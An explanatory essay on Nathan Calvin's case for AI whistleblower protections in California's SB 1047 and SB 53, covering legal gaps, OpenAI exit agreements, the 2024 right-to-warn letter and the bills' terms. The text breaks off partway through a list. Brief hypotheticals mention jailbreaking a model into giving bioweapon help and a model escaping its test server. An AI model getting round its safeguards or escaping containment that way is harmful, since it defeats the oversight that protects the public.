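# Nathan Calvin's arguments for AI whistleblower protections in SB 1047 and SB 53

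## The gap in the law and the 2024 "right to warn" letter

Nathan Calvin is a lawyer who helped shape two California bills on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, a year later. Both bills placed duties on AI developers and included whistleblower protections, which ban punishing workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. During the fight over SB 1047, Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which 80,000 Hours described in its interview with him as the advocacy affiliate of a technical research organisation. He is now general counsel and vice president of state affairs at Encode, a nonprofit that set out to bring young people into AI policy. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard calls him a central figure behind SB 53.

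The Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047 and Encode co-sponsored SB 53. In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that backs it and helps draft it. The legislator who introduces the bill, who would be called its sponsor in Congress, is its "author". State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco authored both bills. On The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast discussion of SB 1047, Calvin explained that Wiener had announced in mid-2023 that he wanted to legislate on the subject, and then asked the Action Fund and the other co-sponsors to help work out the details. According to Calvin, the sponsors gave technical advice, and Wiener and his legislative director made the final decisions. Calvin therefore speaks as an advocate who helped with the drafting.

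### Dangerous but lawful

In 2024 the main protection for a worker at a Californian AI company was Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, which applies in every industry. The California Legislature's *CA Labor Code § 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from adopting any rule that stops an employee from reporting a violation of law to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate it. It also bars retaliation, such as dismissal or demotion. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe there was a violation.

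However, the Californian statute covers only suspected violations, which leaves a gap where no law prohibits the conduct. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a research institute on law and AI, rates the statute as quite strong but lists this omission first among its faults. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also points out that the statute covers employees but not contractors.

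Suppose an engineer testing a new model before release finds that, with a little jailbreaking (wording requests to get around the model's safeguards), it gives extremely effective help with building a biological weapon. The managers read the results and release the model anyway, which no law or regulation forbids. The engineer writes in confidence to a state official, and the company fires the engineer the next day. An engineer who had reported overtime violations would have a case under Section 1102.5, but this engineer has no remedy under it because they cannot name a law that the company seemed to be breaking.

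Other laws do little to close this gap. No general federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has legislated industry by industry, so a railroad worker who reports a hazardous condition has protection that an AI engineer lacks. Courts in many states bar employers from firing someone for a reason that violates a clear public policy, but LawAI warns that workers can rarely tell in advance whether that doctrine will apply, even with a lawyer's help. Test results may also be trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose such secrets to an official in confidence, but this protection, too, covers only reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. An engineer who discloses secret test results to report a danger that breaks no law therefore risks a lawsuit as well as losing the job.

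Such a release might be illegal. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, discuss a similar case, in which a model can plan devastating cyberattacks and the company also misstates its test results in public. They allow that an enterprising prosecutor might bring successful charges after a disaster, because some American criminal laws are very broad. But the employee has to decide whether to speak up before any disaster, when the illegality is highly uncertain at best, and someone who doubts that the law will protect them may well keep quiet. Bullock and Arnold give file sharing as an example of law lagging behind technology. Napster started in 1999, and courts were still settling which such services were legal in 2005.

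Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, has also described a real but much milder incident of roughly this kind. He says that in 2022 Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India early access to an OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's safety procedures called for. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported the allegation. A company's internal procedures are not law, so a worker who had reported the matter to the state would have struggled to show that Section 1102.5 covered the report.

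### The OpenAI exit agreements

The gap drew little notice until May 2024, when OpenAI's exit agreement attracted attention. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, Kokotajlo announced his resignation in April on LessWrong, an online forum. On 11 May he commented there that he had refused to sign the agreement, and that the equity he had given up by refusing was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

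Six days later Kelsey Piper of Vox published an investigation of the agreements. Departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, even on the basis of publicly known facts, and not to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose equity that had already vested. OpenAI appears to have used such terms since 2017. The secrecy clause largely explains why outsiders had not heard of them, since most of the people who knew had signed. One estimate on LessWrong was that more than 500 people had signed.

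The day after the Vox article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known that the agreements allowed this. Vox then reported that Altman and other senior leaders had signed off on the provisions. In a memo to former staff, the company said it had never cancelled vested units and never would. It promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it unless the non-disparagement promise was mutual. According to AIWI, five people have since disclosed that OpenAI released them.

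If the memo is right, OpenAI had threatened people with the penalty but never imposed it. The threat alone could keep them quiet almost as well, since they had to decide whether to speak without knowing whether the company would carry it out. One company's promise also did not change the law, and Bullock and Arnold point out that any other developer remained free to offer its staff similar terms. Anthropic, a rival developer, had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements, and one of its co-founders wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since 1 June.

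That same month, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that the company's non-disclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower rules. The Commission bars agreements that don't exempt reports to it about securities violations, so whistleblowers worried about AI risk had to base their legal argument on a securities rule.

### The letter of 4 June 2024

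Thirteen people signed the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024), which came out less than three weeks after the Vox article. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Six people signed anonymously, four of them still at OpenAI, and Nanda was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free.

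The signatories argued that AI companies know things the public does not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how serious the risks are. The companies have weak obligations to share some of this with governments and none to share it with civil society, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments can oversee them effectively, the signatories said, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stop those employees from voicing concerns to anyone except the company, which may itself be the problem. Existing whistleblower law does not help, the signatories wrote, because it deals with illegal activity and "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated."

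That last step is the gap in Section 1102.5, as seen by the people inside it. The letter did not ask for a new statute, however. Its four requests all went to the companies:

1. A company should neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and should not punish such criticism by holding back vested economic benefits. This answers the exit agreements directly.
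2. It should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
3. It should support a culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, so long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
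4. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth request went furthest, and the signatories qualified it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Where a company had no such process, they held that employees should remain free to go to the public. A company that wanted to avoid leaks would therefore have had a reason to create the anonymous process described in the second request.

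OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held responded that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Held also pointed to an anonymous hotline, open since April, and a new safety committee of the board. Google did not comment. Daniel Ziegler, a signatory, told CNN that it was hard for outsiders to tell how seriously OpenAI took its commitments. A hotline run by the employer meets at most part of the second request, because the signatories wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent body.

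### What the letter changed in SB 1047

The whistleblower clause in SB 1047 predates the letter. Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), prepared for a hearing on 2 April, summarises the 20 March version. Under that version, a developer could not prevent employees from telling the state's Attorney General that it was out of compliance, or retaliate against those who did. The 16 April text, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), expressly based this ban on Section 1102.5 and widened "employee" to include contractors and unpaid advisers who assess a model's hazardous capabilities.

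Calvin described that clause in May, before the letter appeared. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that some of the bill's whistleblower protections also applied to people whom the labs bring in to do testing. The host, Nathan Labenz, had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, under a non-disclosure agreement, and had worried less about the model than about how few people seemed to be testing it. After he discussed this with a few people in AI safety, OpenAI removed him from the programme. Section 1102.5 covers only employees, so it offers little protection to someone in that position.

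In the spring the clause still protected only reports about a breach of rules, which was also the main limit of Section 1102.5. SB 1047 would have made this limit matter less by creating new rules for developers. One would have barred them from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of enabling mass casualties or comparable harm, so the engineer in the bioweapon example could have cited it. But the engineer would still have had to present the danger as a violation, and the bill at that stage let developers certify some models as exempt from most of its duties.

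The bill's whistleblower protections were expanded after the letter. On 18 June, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened their analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with the letter's first three paragraphs, though they misdated it by two days and credited it to OpenAI employees alone. The whistleblower clause then covered only non-compliance. One of the commitments they listed from Wiener was to expand the protections together with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. The Markup reported the expansion on 12 August. The digests of successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that an employee could now also report that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whether or not the developer had broken a rule. "Critical harm" was the bill's term for mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

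The clause dates from March at the latest, so the letter did not produce it, though it may well have helped to widen it at the point its signatories had complained about. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the privacy committee, told The Markup that she had helped add the protections because industry insiders reported feeling muzzled by punitive non-disclosure agreements. Given the clause's date, she must have been referring to the expansion. Her remark also suggests that the exit agreements mattered to her at least as much as the letter's argument about unregulated risk.

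Kokotajlo also told the same reporters that if the bill had been in force in 2022, it would have prevented the release in India or led an employee to report it promptly. This is doubtful because the bill applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the most advanced models of mid-2024 at about a tenth of that, and the model released in India, GPT-4, was older.

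### The staff letters of August and September

By late August the bill was days from its final votes, and OpenAI had come out against it. On 22 August two of the June signatories, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), sent their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* to Newsom and the leaders of both legislative chambers. They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its systems safe and had resigned because they lost trust that it would develop them responsibly. They argued that employees are the first to know when a developer does something seriously unsafe, so silencing them puts everyone at risk.

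As evidence, they cited the exit agreements, the release in India, a major security breach, and the departure of leading safety researchers. Only two items bear directly on retaliation: the threat to vested equity, and their statement that OpenAI fired a colleague "in part" for raising concerns about security practices, a charge they did not argue further. They conceded that none of the incidents had caused catastrophic harm, and said this was because truly dangerous systems did not yet exist.

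They then answered OpenAI's objections. OpenAI had argued that regulation should be left to Washington. They replied that the federal proposals it cited did not protect whistleblowers, and that Congress had made clear it would not pass meaningful AI regulation. OpenAI had also warned that developers would leave California. They replied that the bill covered anyone doing business in the state, wherever they were based, and that OpenAI had given a similar warning about the European Union's AI Act without leaving. They also praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, which they saw as a fair way to guard intellectual property. The two men backed SB 1047 even though it did not offer the freedom to go to the public as a last resort, which they had asked for in June.

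Ten days before this letter, an OpenAI spokesperson told The Markup that the company's policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with any national, federal, state or local government agency. As written, that protection is broader than Section 1102.5 because it does not require a violation of law, but it is only a promise by the employer. When OpenAI published the policy that October, AIWI judged that its ban on retaliation might be voluntary rather than legally binding, which would leave a dismissed worker with little basis for a lawsuit.

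In September more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies signed another letter, urging Newsom to sign the bill. He vetoed it on 29 September. Broad-Cavanagh noted in *Governor Newsom Vetoes SB 1047, Rejecting AI Whistleblower Protections* that the veto also blocked the bill's ban on retaliation. The Markup found little about whistleblowers in the lengthy letters that three of the bill's large opponents, Meta, Microsoft and Google, had sent to lawmakers.

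## Calvin's case, premise by premise

Calvin argued for whistleblower protection in passing, in interviews and debates about the bills as a whole. He came closest to setting out the argument in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*, a Cognitive Revolution debate recorded around 23 August 2024, shortly before the bill's final votes. There he gave what he called the central case for the bill. Scientists and people inside the labs disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe within years, he argued, and this is itself a reason for care. Companies have promised to test their models, but "immense commercial pressure" makes it unclear how well they will do so. The law should therefore restate their duty to take reasonable care and require them to disclose their precautions. It should also mean "employees when they do have concerns being able to actually speak to someone".

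Together with his other remarks, this gives an argument with four premises:

1. Voluntary safety promises weaken under commercial pressure.
2. Published safety plans mean little unless worried staff can take their concerns to someone.
3. Protecting those staff costs little and is worthwhile whether or not AI proves catastrophic.
4. A statute does all this more durably than a president's executive order.

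### Promises under commercial pressure

Developers had made the promises voluntarily, at the White House and later in Seoul, agreeing to test for severe risks and take cybersecurity seriously. Calvin told 80,000 Hours on 19 August 2024 that safety was a collective action problem. He argued that companies left to themselves will put revenue and fast releases first, so SB 1047 would turn the commitments into law. He was also wary of executives who say they want regulation. In his view, they often want the government to make everyone else do what they already do, and to let them certify themselves.

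As evidence, Calvin pointed to people who had left the companies, though he named no specific broken promise. Some of those people have said much the same. Saunders (2024) repeated in Senate testimony, the month after he and Kokotajlo wrote to Newsom, that he had "lost faith" that OpenAI would make responsible decisions on its own. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published on the day of the right to warn letter, described a pattern that went beyond OpenAI. In its account, executives favour a safety team until commercial incentives take over and the team's funding shrinks. Some members then speak out, and the company dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's earlier examples were Frances Haugen at Meta and Timnit Gebru at Google.

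But people who resign in protest aren't typical of a company's staff, and their loss of trust doesn't show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who took part in both of the podcast's debates on the bill, thought the labs were clearly keeping at least some of their promises. Commercial pressure also doesn't affect every company in the same way. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) accused OpenAI of fearmongering about SB 1047, but credited Anthropic with raising specific concerns and then judging that the amended bill would probably do more good than harm.

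Calvin also gave Anthropic credit, but he said it was still a large company with a large company's incentives. Two later developments partly support him. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that current as well as former employees signed the September 2024 letter supporting the bill. In 2026, Jacob Coxon, a whistleblower from Anthropic, told the New York City Council that companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Digital Journal's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Martindale's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (2026) reported that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were by then calling for a general slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dismissed the worries as "made up". Executives who want a slowdown that also binds their rivals are close to accepting Calvin's point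 about collective action.

None of this proves that a particular company broke a particular promise. Calvin's case even depended partly on the companies behaving well, since he argued that SB 1047 would be easy to comply with because they said they were already doing most of what it required. That argument is compatible with his first premise if the premise is a forecast that companies may be keeping their promises now but stop when competition gets harder. A forecast is enough to justify whistleblower protection, because a ban on retaliation places very little burden on a company that never retaliates.

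### Someone to tell

Calvin mentioned transparency and employees' freedom to speak in the same sentence without explaining how one depends on the other, but the design of SB 1047 makes the connection fairly clear. Calvin accepted that the companies had far more expertise than California's officials, so the bill let them decide how to test their models instead of sending in government testers. The companies could also redact the safety plans they published. Outsiders would therefore read a company's edited account of tests it had designed and run itself, and its employees would be best placed to know whether that account was true.

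The bill also required companies to hire an outside auditor from 2026, and better auditors would reduce the need for whistleblowers. But in the May 2024 debate on The Cognitive Revolution, Calvin had already worried that a company would pay a firm such as Deloitte to go through a checklist and then consider its own responsibility met.

His opponent in both debates, Dean Ball, had a similar worry about the state. Ball was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, and by his own account the first public critic of SB 1047. In August he described a future in which officials issue generic guidelines, companies comply as a formality, and something terrible happens because everyone has grown complacent. Ball meant this as an objection to the bill, but it is also a good reason to protect an employee who can see that a model is dangerous even though the company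 has followed every guideline.

Ball's doubts about California's competence are harder to answer. SB 1047 assigned the job of writing guidelines to the Government Operations Agency, which Ball compared to a back office for personnel and IT. An engineer's warning is of little use if nobody who receives it can tell whether it is serious. Calvin replied that the bill relied on the companies' expertise for this reason, but that does not settle who should assess a report that a company disputes. The person making the report understands the tests and can help by explaining them, but an official still has to decide whether to act.

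SB 53 later made the link between safety plans and staff explicit. LawAI explains that employees can now report a large developer for making materially false statements about its published safety framework or for not following it. The plans rely on staff reports, but staff can report a danger even if the company has published no plan. Encode (2025), in a release of 18 March, described its aim in sponsoring SB 53 simply as establishing whistleblower protections for AI employees. Wiener announced the transparency requirement later, in July.

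### The May 2024 debate

Nathan Labenz, who hosted both debates, had been in a situation like the one Calvin described when OpenAI dropped him from its testing of GPT-4. He recalled that few of the couple of dozen testers in a Slack channel were doing much, and said OpenAI would tell him nothing about its other safety plans. He had concluded that the model was safe to release, and he could see why the company came to see him as a "loose cannon" after he consulted outsiders.

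Labenz proposed a whistleblower provision for what he called "observed model behavior". Under it, anyone who saw a model do something alarming would be free to tell the public what it did, while the techniques used to build it could stay secret. His example was a model that breaks out of one test server and gets onto another. He wanted to combine the provision with a guarantee that outside testers could examine models before release, and a short list of capabilities no model may have.

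The clause's coverage of outside testers, which Calvin had mentioned earlier, would not have helped Labenz. He would have counted as a protected person, but at the time the clause protected only reports to the Attorney General about non-compliance. Labenz had no breach to report, and he had spoken to private individuals.

In his answer to Labenz, Calvin agreed that too few people were examining these models and said that companies' trade secrets made outside access difficult. He noted that under the bill, developers would report safety incidents to a new state office, which could publish some of them, and conceded that this mechanism should be cleaner. He did not say whether he would let testers go to the public themselves.

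Ball, on the other hand, told Labenz that "the whistleblower provisions are great" and that legal protection for independent researchers was a smart move. In the same answer he called bills like SB 1047 a rather desperate attempt to freeze the present in amber. He objected to a central regulator and to rules aimed at models instead of at how people use them, but a ban on retaliation requires neither. None of the remaining objections he went through in August concerned whistleblowers.

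In the exchange, Ball rejected nearly all of SB 1047 but still wanted to protect whistleblowers. LawAI found whistleblower legislation less controversial than one might expect, even among industry figures who usually oppose regulation. Newman, who had mostly asked questions in the debates, endorsed SB 53's whistleblower protections in July 2025 as sensible steps that would not interfere with innovation.

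Ball and Calvin may not have been agreeing to the same thing. Ball was responding to an idea that would let testers speak to the public, while Calvin's bill protected only reports to officials. They did not discuss whether the worker must suspect a violation of law, or what should happen when the alarming behaviour is a trade secret. Nobody in the debate disputed covering outside testers, but that coverage did not last. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the removal of contractors among the later changes to SB 53.

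In August 2025, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home with a subpoena from OpenAI, which also subpoenaed Encode. That October, after Newsom had signed the bill, Calvin accused the company of using its lawsuit with Elon Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics, and wrote that it had demanded his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The nine requests, which thezvi reproduced in *OpenAI #15*, don't mention former employees, but they cover all communications about SB 53 and about OpenAI's governance, which would include any messages with former staff on those subjects. Calvin therefore described the subpoena's scope accurately, but this isn't evidence that OpenAI was looking for former employees in particular. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of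 Musk's arguments and that the company wanted to know who funded it and whether it was working with OpenAI's competitors. He called subpoenas a routine step, said that lawyers normally negotiate such broad wording down, and denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Encode refused to hand over any documents and, according to Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, heard nothing more. Whatever OpenAI's motive, former employees who had confided in Encode had reason to worry, and neither bill would have protected messages to an advocacy group.

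### What protection costs

In the August debate, Calvin divided policies by how much one must believe about AI to support them. He argued that an international pause, or a licence for every large training run, makes sense only to someone fairly sure that the danger is great, because the downsides are so large. But he thought transparency, government guidelines and whistleblower protections were good policy across many possibilities for how big a deal AI turns out to be. He compared the situation to discovering a new virus that might fizzle out or cause a pandemic. It would be wrong to shut down society at that point, but sensible to start work on a vaccine.

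Calvin returned to the point in *Why is the question no longer whether government regulates AI but how?*, an interview that Encode posted in about July 2026. He said that some measures improve safety "without meaningfully increasing restriction", and named transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. The often-quoted word "burdenless" comes from Adam Billen, Calvin's colleague at Encode, who applied it to whistleblower protections in the March 2025 release. Calvin's quoted remarks in that release and the one in July were about transparency and voluntary commitments.

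His wording is easier to defend than Billen's. A whistleblower law restricts how a company may treat its staff but not what it may build or release, so it can burden a company without restricting development. When Calvin made similar claims to 80,000 Hours about SB 1047 as a whole, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that it was dismissive to suggest the bill would cost nothing if the risks were not real. Calvin answered that testing and compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the price of training a model, which is $1 million to $9 million for a $100 million model. He compared this to insuring a house that will probably not burn down. His estimate is of little use for judging the burden of whistleblower protections, which depends more on disputes and secrets than on testing.

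One of his arguments for the rest of the bill does not apply to the whistleblower protections either. He liked legal liability because a company pays nothing if its model causes no harm. A whistleblower law can cost a company money even then. The usual test is whether the worker had reasonable grounds for concern, so the law also protects workers who turn out to be wrong. The company may have to answer an investigation, and it risks a lawsuit if it later dismisses the worker, even for unrelated reasons. Companies did raise concerns of this kind about SB 53. Sunny Gandhi, another of Calvin's colleagues, told San Francisco Public Press that they had warned Wiener's team about insiders revealing proprietary information.

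These burdens seem small compared with the possible benefit if even a few reports concern real dangers, and a confidential report to an official exposes far less than a leak. But the burdens grow as the law covers more people and lets them speak more freely. The claim that protection "costs little" is therefore most convincing for a narrow law, and Labenz's version would burden companies more than the one Calvin was defending.

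Calvin also thought that delaying regulation would lead to harsher rules later. Ball had argued in May that the United States effectively outlawed nuclear power after a few accidents, and that AI had not yet had its Chernobyl or Three Mile Island. In the later interview, Calvin used the same two accidents to argue the opposite. If AI goes unregulated until something similar happens, he said, the public's tolerance for risk will collapse and much harsher rules will follow. He had made a similar argument in the August debate, when he warned of hurried national security measures like the Patriot Act. Ball, who preferred to wait, had conceded that this was the major risk of doing so.

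### Why a statute, and whom it reaches

President Biden's 2023 executive order dealt with much the same dangers as SB 1047, so Rodriguez asked Calvin what the bill would add. Calvin replied that the order required companies to report certain training runs and test results, but had no whistleblower protections, liability for harm or compulsory audits. He added that a new president could drop the order, or a court could decide that it exceeded the president's powers. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

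State laws are also vulnerable, because Congress can override them. Calvin acknowledged this about SB 1047 to 80,000 Hours, and said he would welcome a good federal standard. He had worked in the Senate for a year and did not expect one soon, given that Congress had still not passed a data privacy law. In 2025 Congress considered overriding the states without setting a federal standard. The proposed moratorium would have blocked state AI legislation for a decade, according to Encode (2025). Encode organised five open letters against it, and the proposal failed that summer.

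Ball argued in August that Congress would act quickly if a company showed a new model doing something frightening. Newman was less confident, since Congress had done little to prepare for the next pandemic even after Covid. Ball's argument also depends on the company showing people what the model had done. If it kept the results to itself, Congress would have nothing to react to unless an employee spoke up. Even someone who prefers to wait for federal action therefore has a reason to want whistleblower protection first.

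In its letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) also said it preferred federal rules. Ball objected more strongly. He said the bill would let California govern technology for the whole country because it covered any company doing business there, and he did not think Texas would accept that. Calvin saw this reach as a strength of the bill's product rules. He cited Proposition 12, a ballot measure that the Supreme Court had upheld. It bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped cages, including pigs raised in other states.

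The whistleblower clause had a narrower reach. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that because it belonged to the labour code, "the employees have to be based in California for California law to apply". This makes Ball's objection much weaker here, since California would be regulating how employers treat workers within its own borders, not in Texas. But if an engineer in San Francisco and a colleague in London found the same fault in the same model, only the engineer in San Francisco could rely on the clause.

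Calvin played down such differences between jurisdictions as "percent changes, not like orders of magnitude". That may be a fair estimate of how much the bill's overall effect depends on location, particularly as several leading developers are based in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the colleague in London gets none of the bill's protection. He also encouraged other large states to pass AI laws, arguing that companies want access to those states' customers. Whistleblower protection, however, depends much more on where staff work than on how many customers a state has.

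## What SB 1047 and SB 53 say about whistleblowers

Calvin seldom discussed the wording of the whistleblower clauses, which changed a good deal between 2024 and 2025. The table compares three versions. The first is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which both chambers passed at the end of August 2024. The second is SB 53 as it stood in early March 2025, taken from *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills. The third is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

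| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 as first drafted | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees and corporate officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on the risk of critical harm | The same groups | Only "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they may report | A breach of the bill's safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even where the company breaks no law | A "critical risk" (more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or false or misleading statements about managing it | A specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules |
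| How sure they must be | Reasonable cause to believe; good faith for the internal channel | The same | The same |
| Who may receive the report | The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The Attorney General, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
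| What contracts may not forbid | The reports above | The draft bans rules and policies that prevent the reports above, but does not mention contracts | The reports above, and any disclosure by a covered employee that Section 1102.5 protects |
| Internal anonymous channel | Required of every developer of a covered model, and open to contractors' staff. It takes reports of violations of law, false safety statements and failure to tell staff about known risks | Required of every developer, for reports of critical risk | Required only of large frontier developers, for covered employees' reports of catastrophic danger or violations of SB 53 |
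| Remedies | The employee may seek an injunction. The Attorney General may sue for damages, legal fees and penalties | The employee may sue, with a shifted burden of proof, possible attorney's fees, and injunctions that stay in force during an appeal | The same as in the first draft |

Under SB 1047, any ordinary employee qualified for whistleblower protection, but a contractor qualified only if their work involved "assessing, managing, or addressing" risk. The first draft of SB 53 copied this passage so closely that it still mentioned "covered models", a term it did not define. The final version of SB 53 applies nearly the same wording about risk to employees, which excludes those who do other work.

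The final SB 53 is broader than SB 1047 in some ways. SB 1047 protected reports to two state offices, but did not expressly protect an employee who told their own manager about a danger that broke no law. The final SB 53 protects covered employees who report such a danger to a manager or to federal authorities. LawAI notes that the law does not define "federal authority", a term that may exclude members of Congress. None of the three versions protects someone who goes to the press.

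### The veto and the working group

Newsom's reasons for rejecting SB 1047 had little to do with whistleblowers. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed at the largest could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

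The veto message does not mention the whistleblower clause, and the objection about small models only partly applies to it. The clause would have let workers report dangers from any AI model, including small ones, but it would have restricted only developers of the most expensive models and those developers' contractors. A worker at a company that made only small models would have had no protection. Calvin did not mention whistleblowers either in his own statement, which Senator Scott Wiener's office released with those of the other co-sponsors. He called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety".

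That September, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. Their working group published its final report on 17 June 2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cited the right to warn letter and named whistleblower protections as a key instrument for increasing transparency.

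The panel wrote that most existing whistleblower laws cover all of an organisation's employees, and that the central question for AI was whether to cover others too, such as contractors. It said wider coverage might make companies more accountable but would also cost more, because developers might need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements. The panel did not choose between the two, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that it had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties.

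Bommasani and colleagues suggested that policymakers might consider protecting workers who report more than violations of the law, since a release that breaches a company's own safety policy may still be lawful. Policymakers could perhaps borrow the idea of "good faith" reporting from cybersecurity.

### From whistleblower bill to transparency law

SB 53's whistleblower clause was in print by early March 2025, before the working group released its first draft on 18 March, so it did not come from the group. The bill's only other part at that time was a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, supported the clause, arguing that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these AI models without information from insiders. The committee had received no timely opposition, and the Senate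 later passed the bill by 37 votes to 0.

Wiener added the transparency duties in July, after the working group's final report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill requiring large developers to publish safety protocols, report on each new model and notify the Attorney General of serious incidents. All their employees could still report a catastrophic risk.

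Contractors had already lost some protection. A separate clause now barred developers from preventing outside firms that worked on catastrophic risk, and those firms' staff, from reporting, but the committee's summary mentions no ban on retaliating against them. A developer apparently could have stopped hiring a testing firm because it made a report. The committee also added independent audits from 2030 and a yearly public summary of whistleblower reports.

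Legislators narrowed the bill in early September, days before the final votes. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing on 11 September, lists 13 changes made "to address opposition concerns". Among other changes, legislators dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that "employee" became "covered employee" in the same round of amendments. Contractors had begun losing protection in July, but most of a developer's own staff had kept full protection until that week.

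Two changes since July widened the clause. The threshold for a catastrophic risk fell from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The ban on retaliation, which the July committee had limited to companies with annual revenue above $100 million, now applied to every frontier developer.

It is not clear who asked for the term "covered employee". Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee gave the outlet letters addressed to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Wiener's staff confirmed that he had talked with TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

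After the amendments, TechNet and two other business groups still objected to a separate whistleblower rule for one industry. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly's floor vote, reproduces their letter. Anthropic supported the amended bill and listed its whistleblower protections among the reasons.

### What the final terms mean

Whether someone is a "covered employee" depends on their responsibility for the risk of "critical safety incidents", of which the law lists four kinds:

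- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
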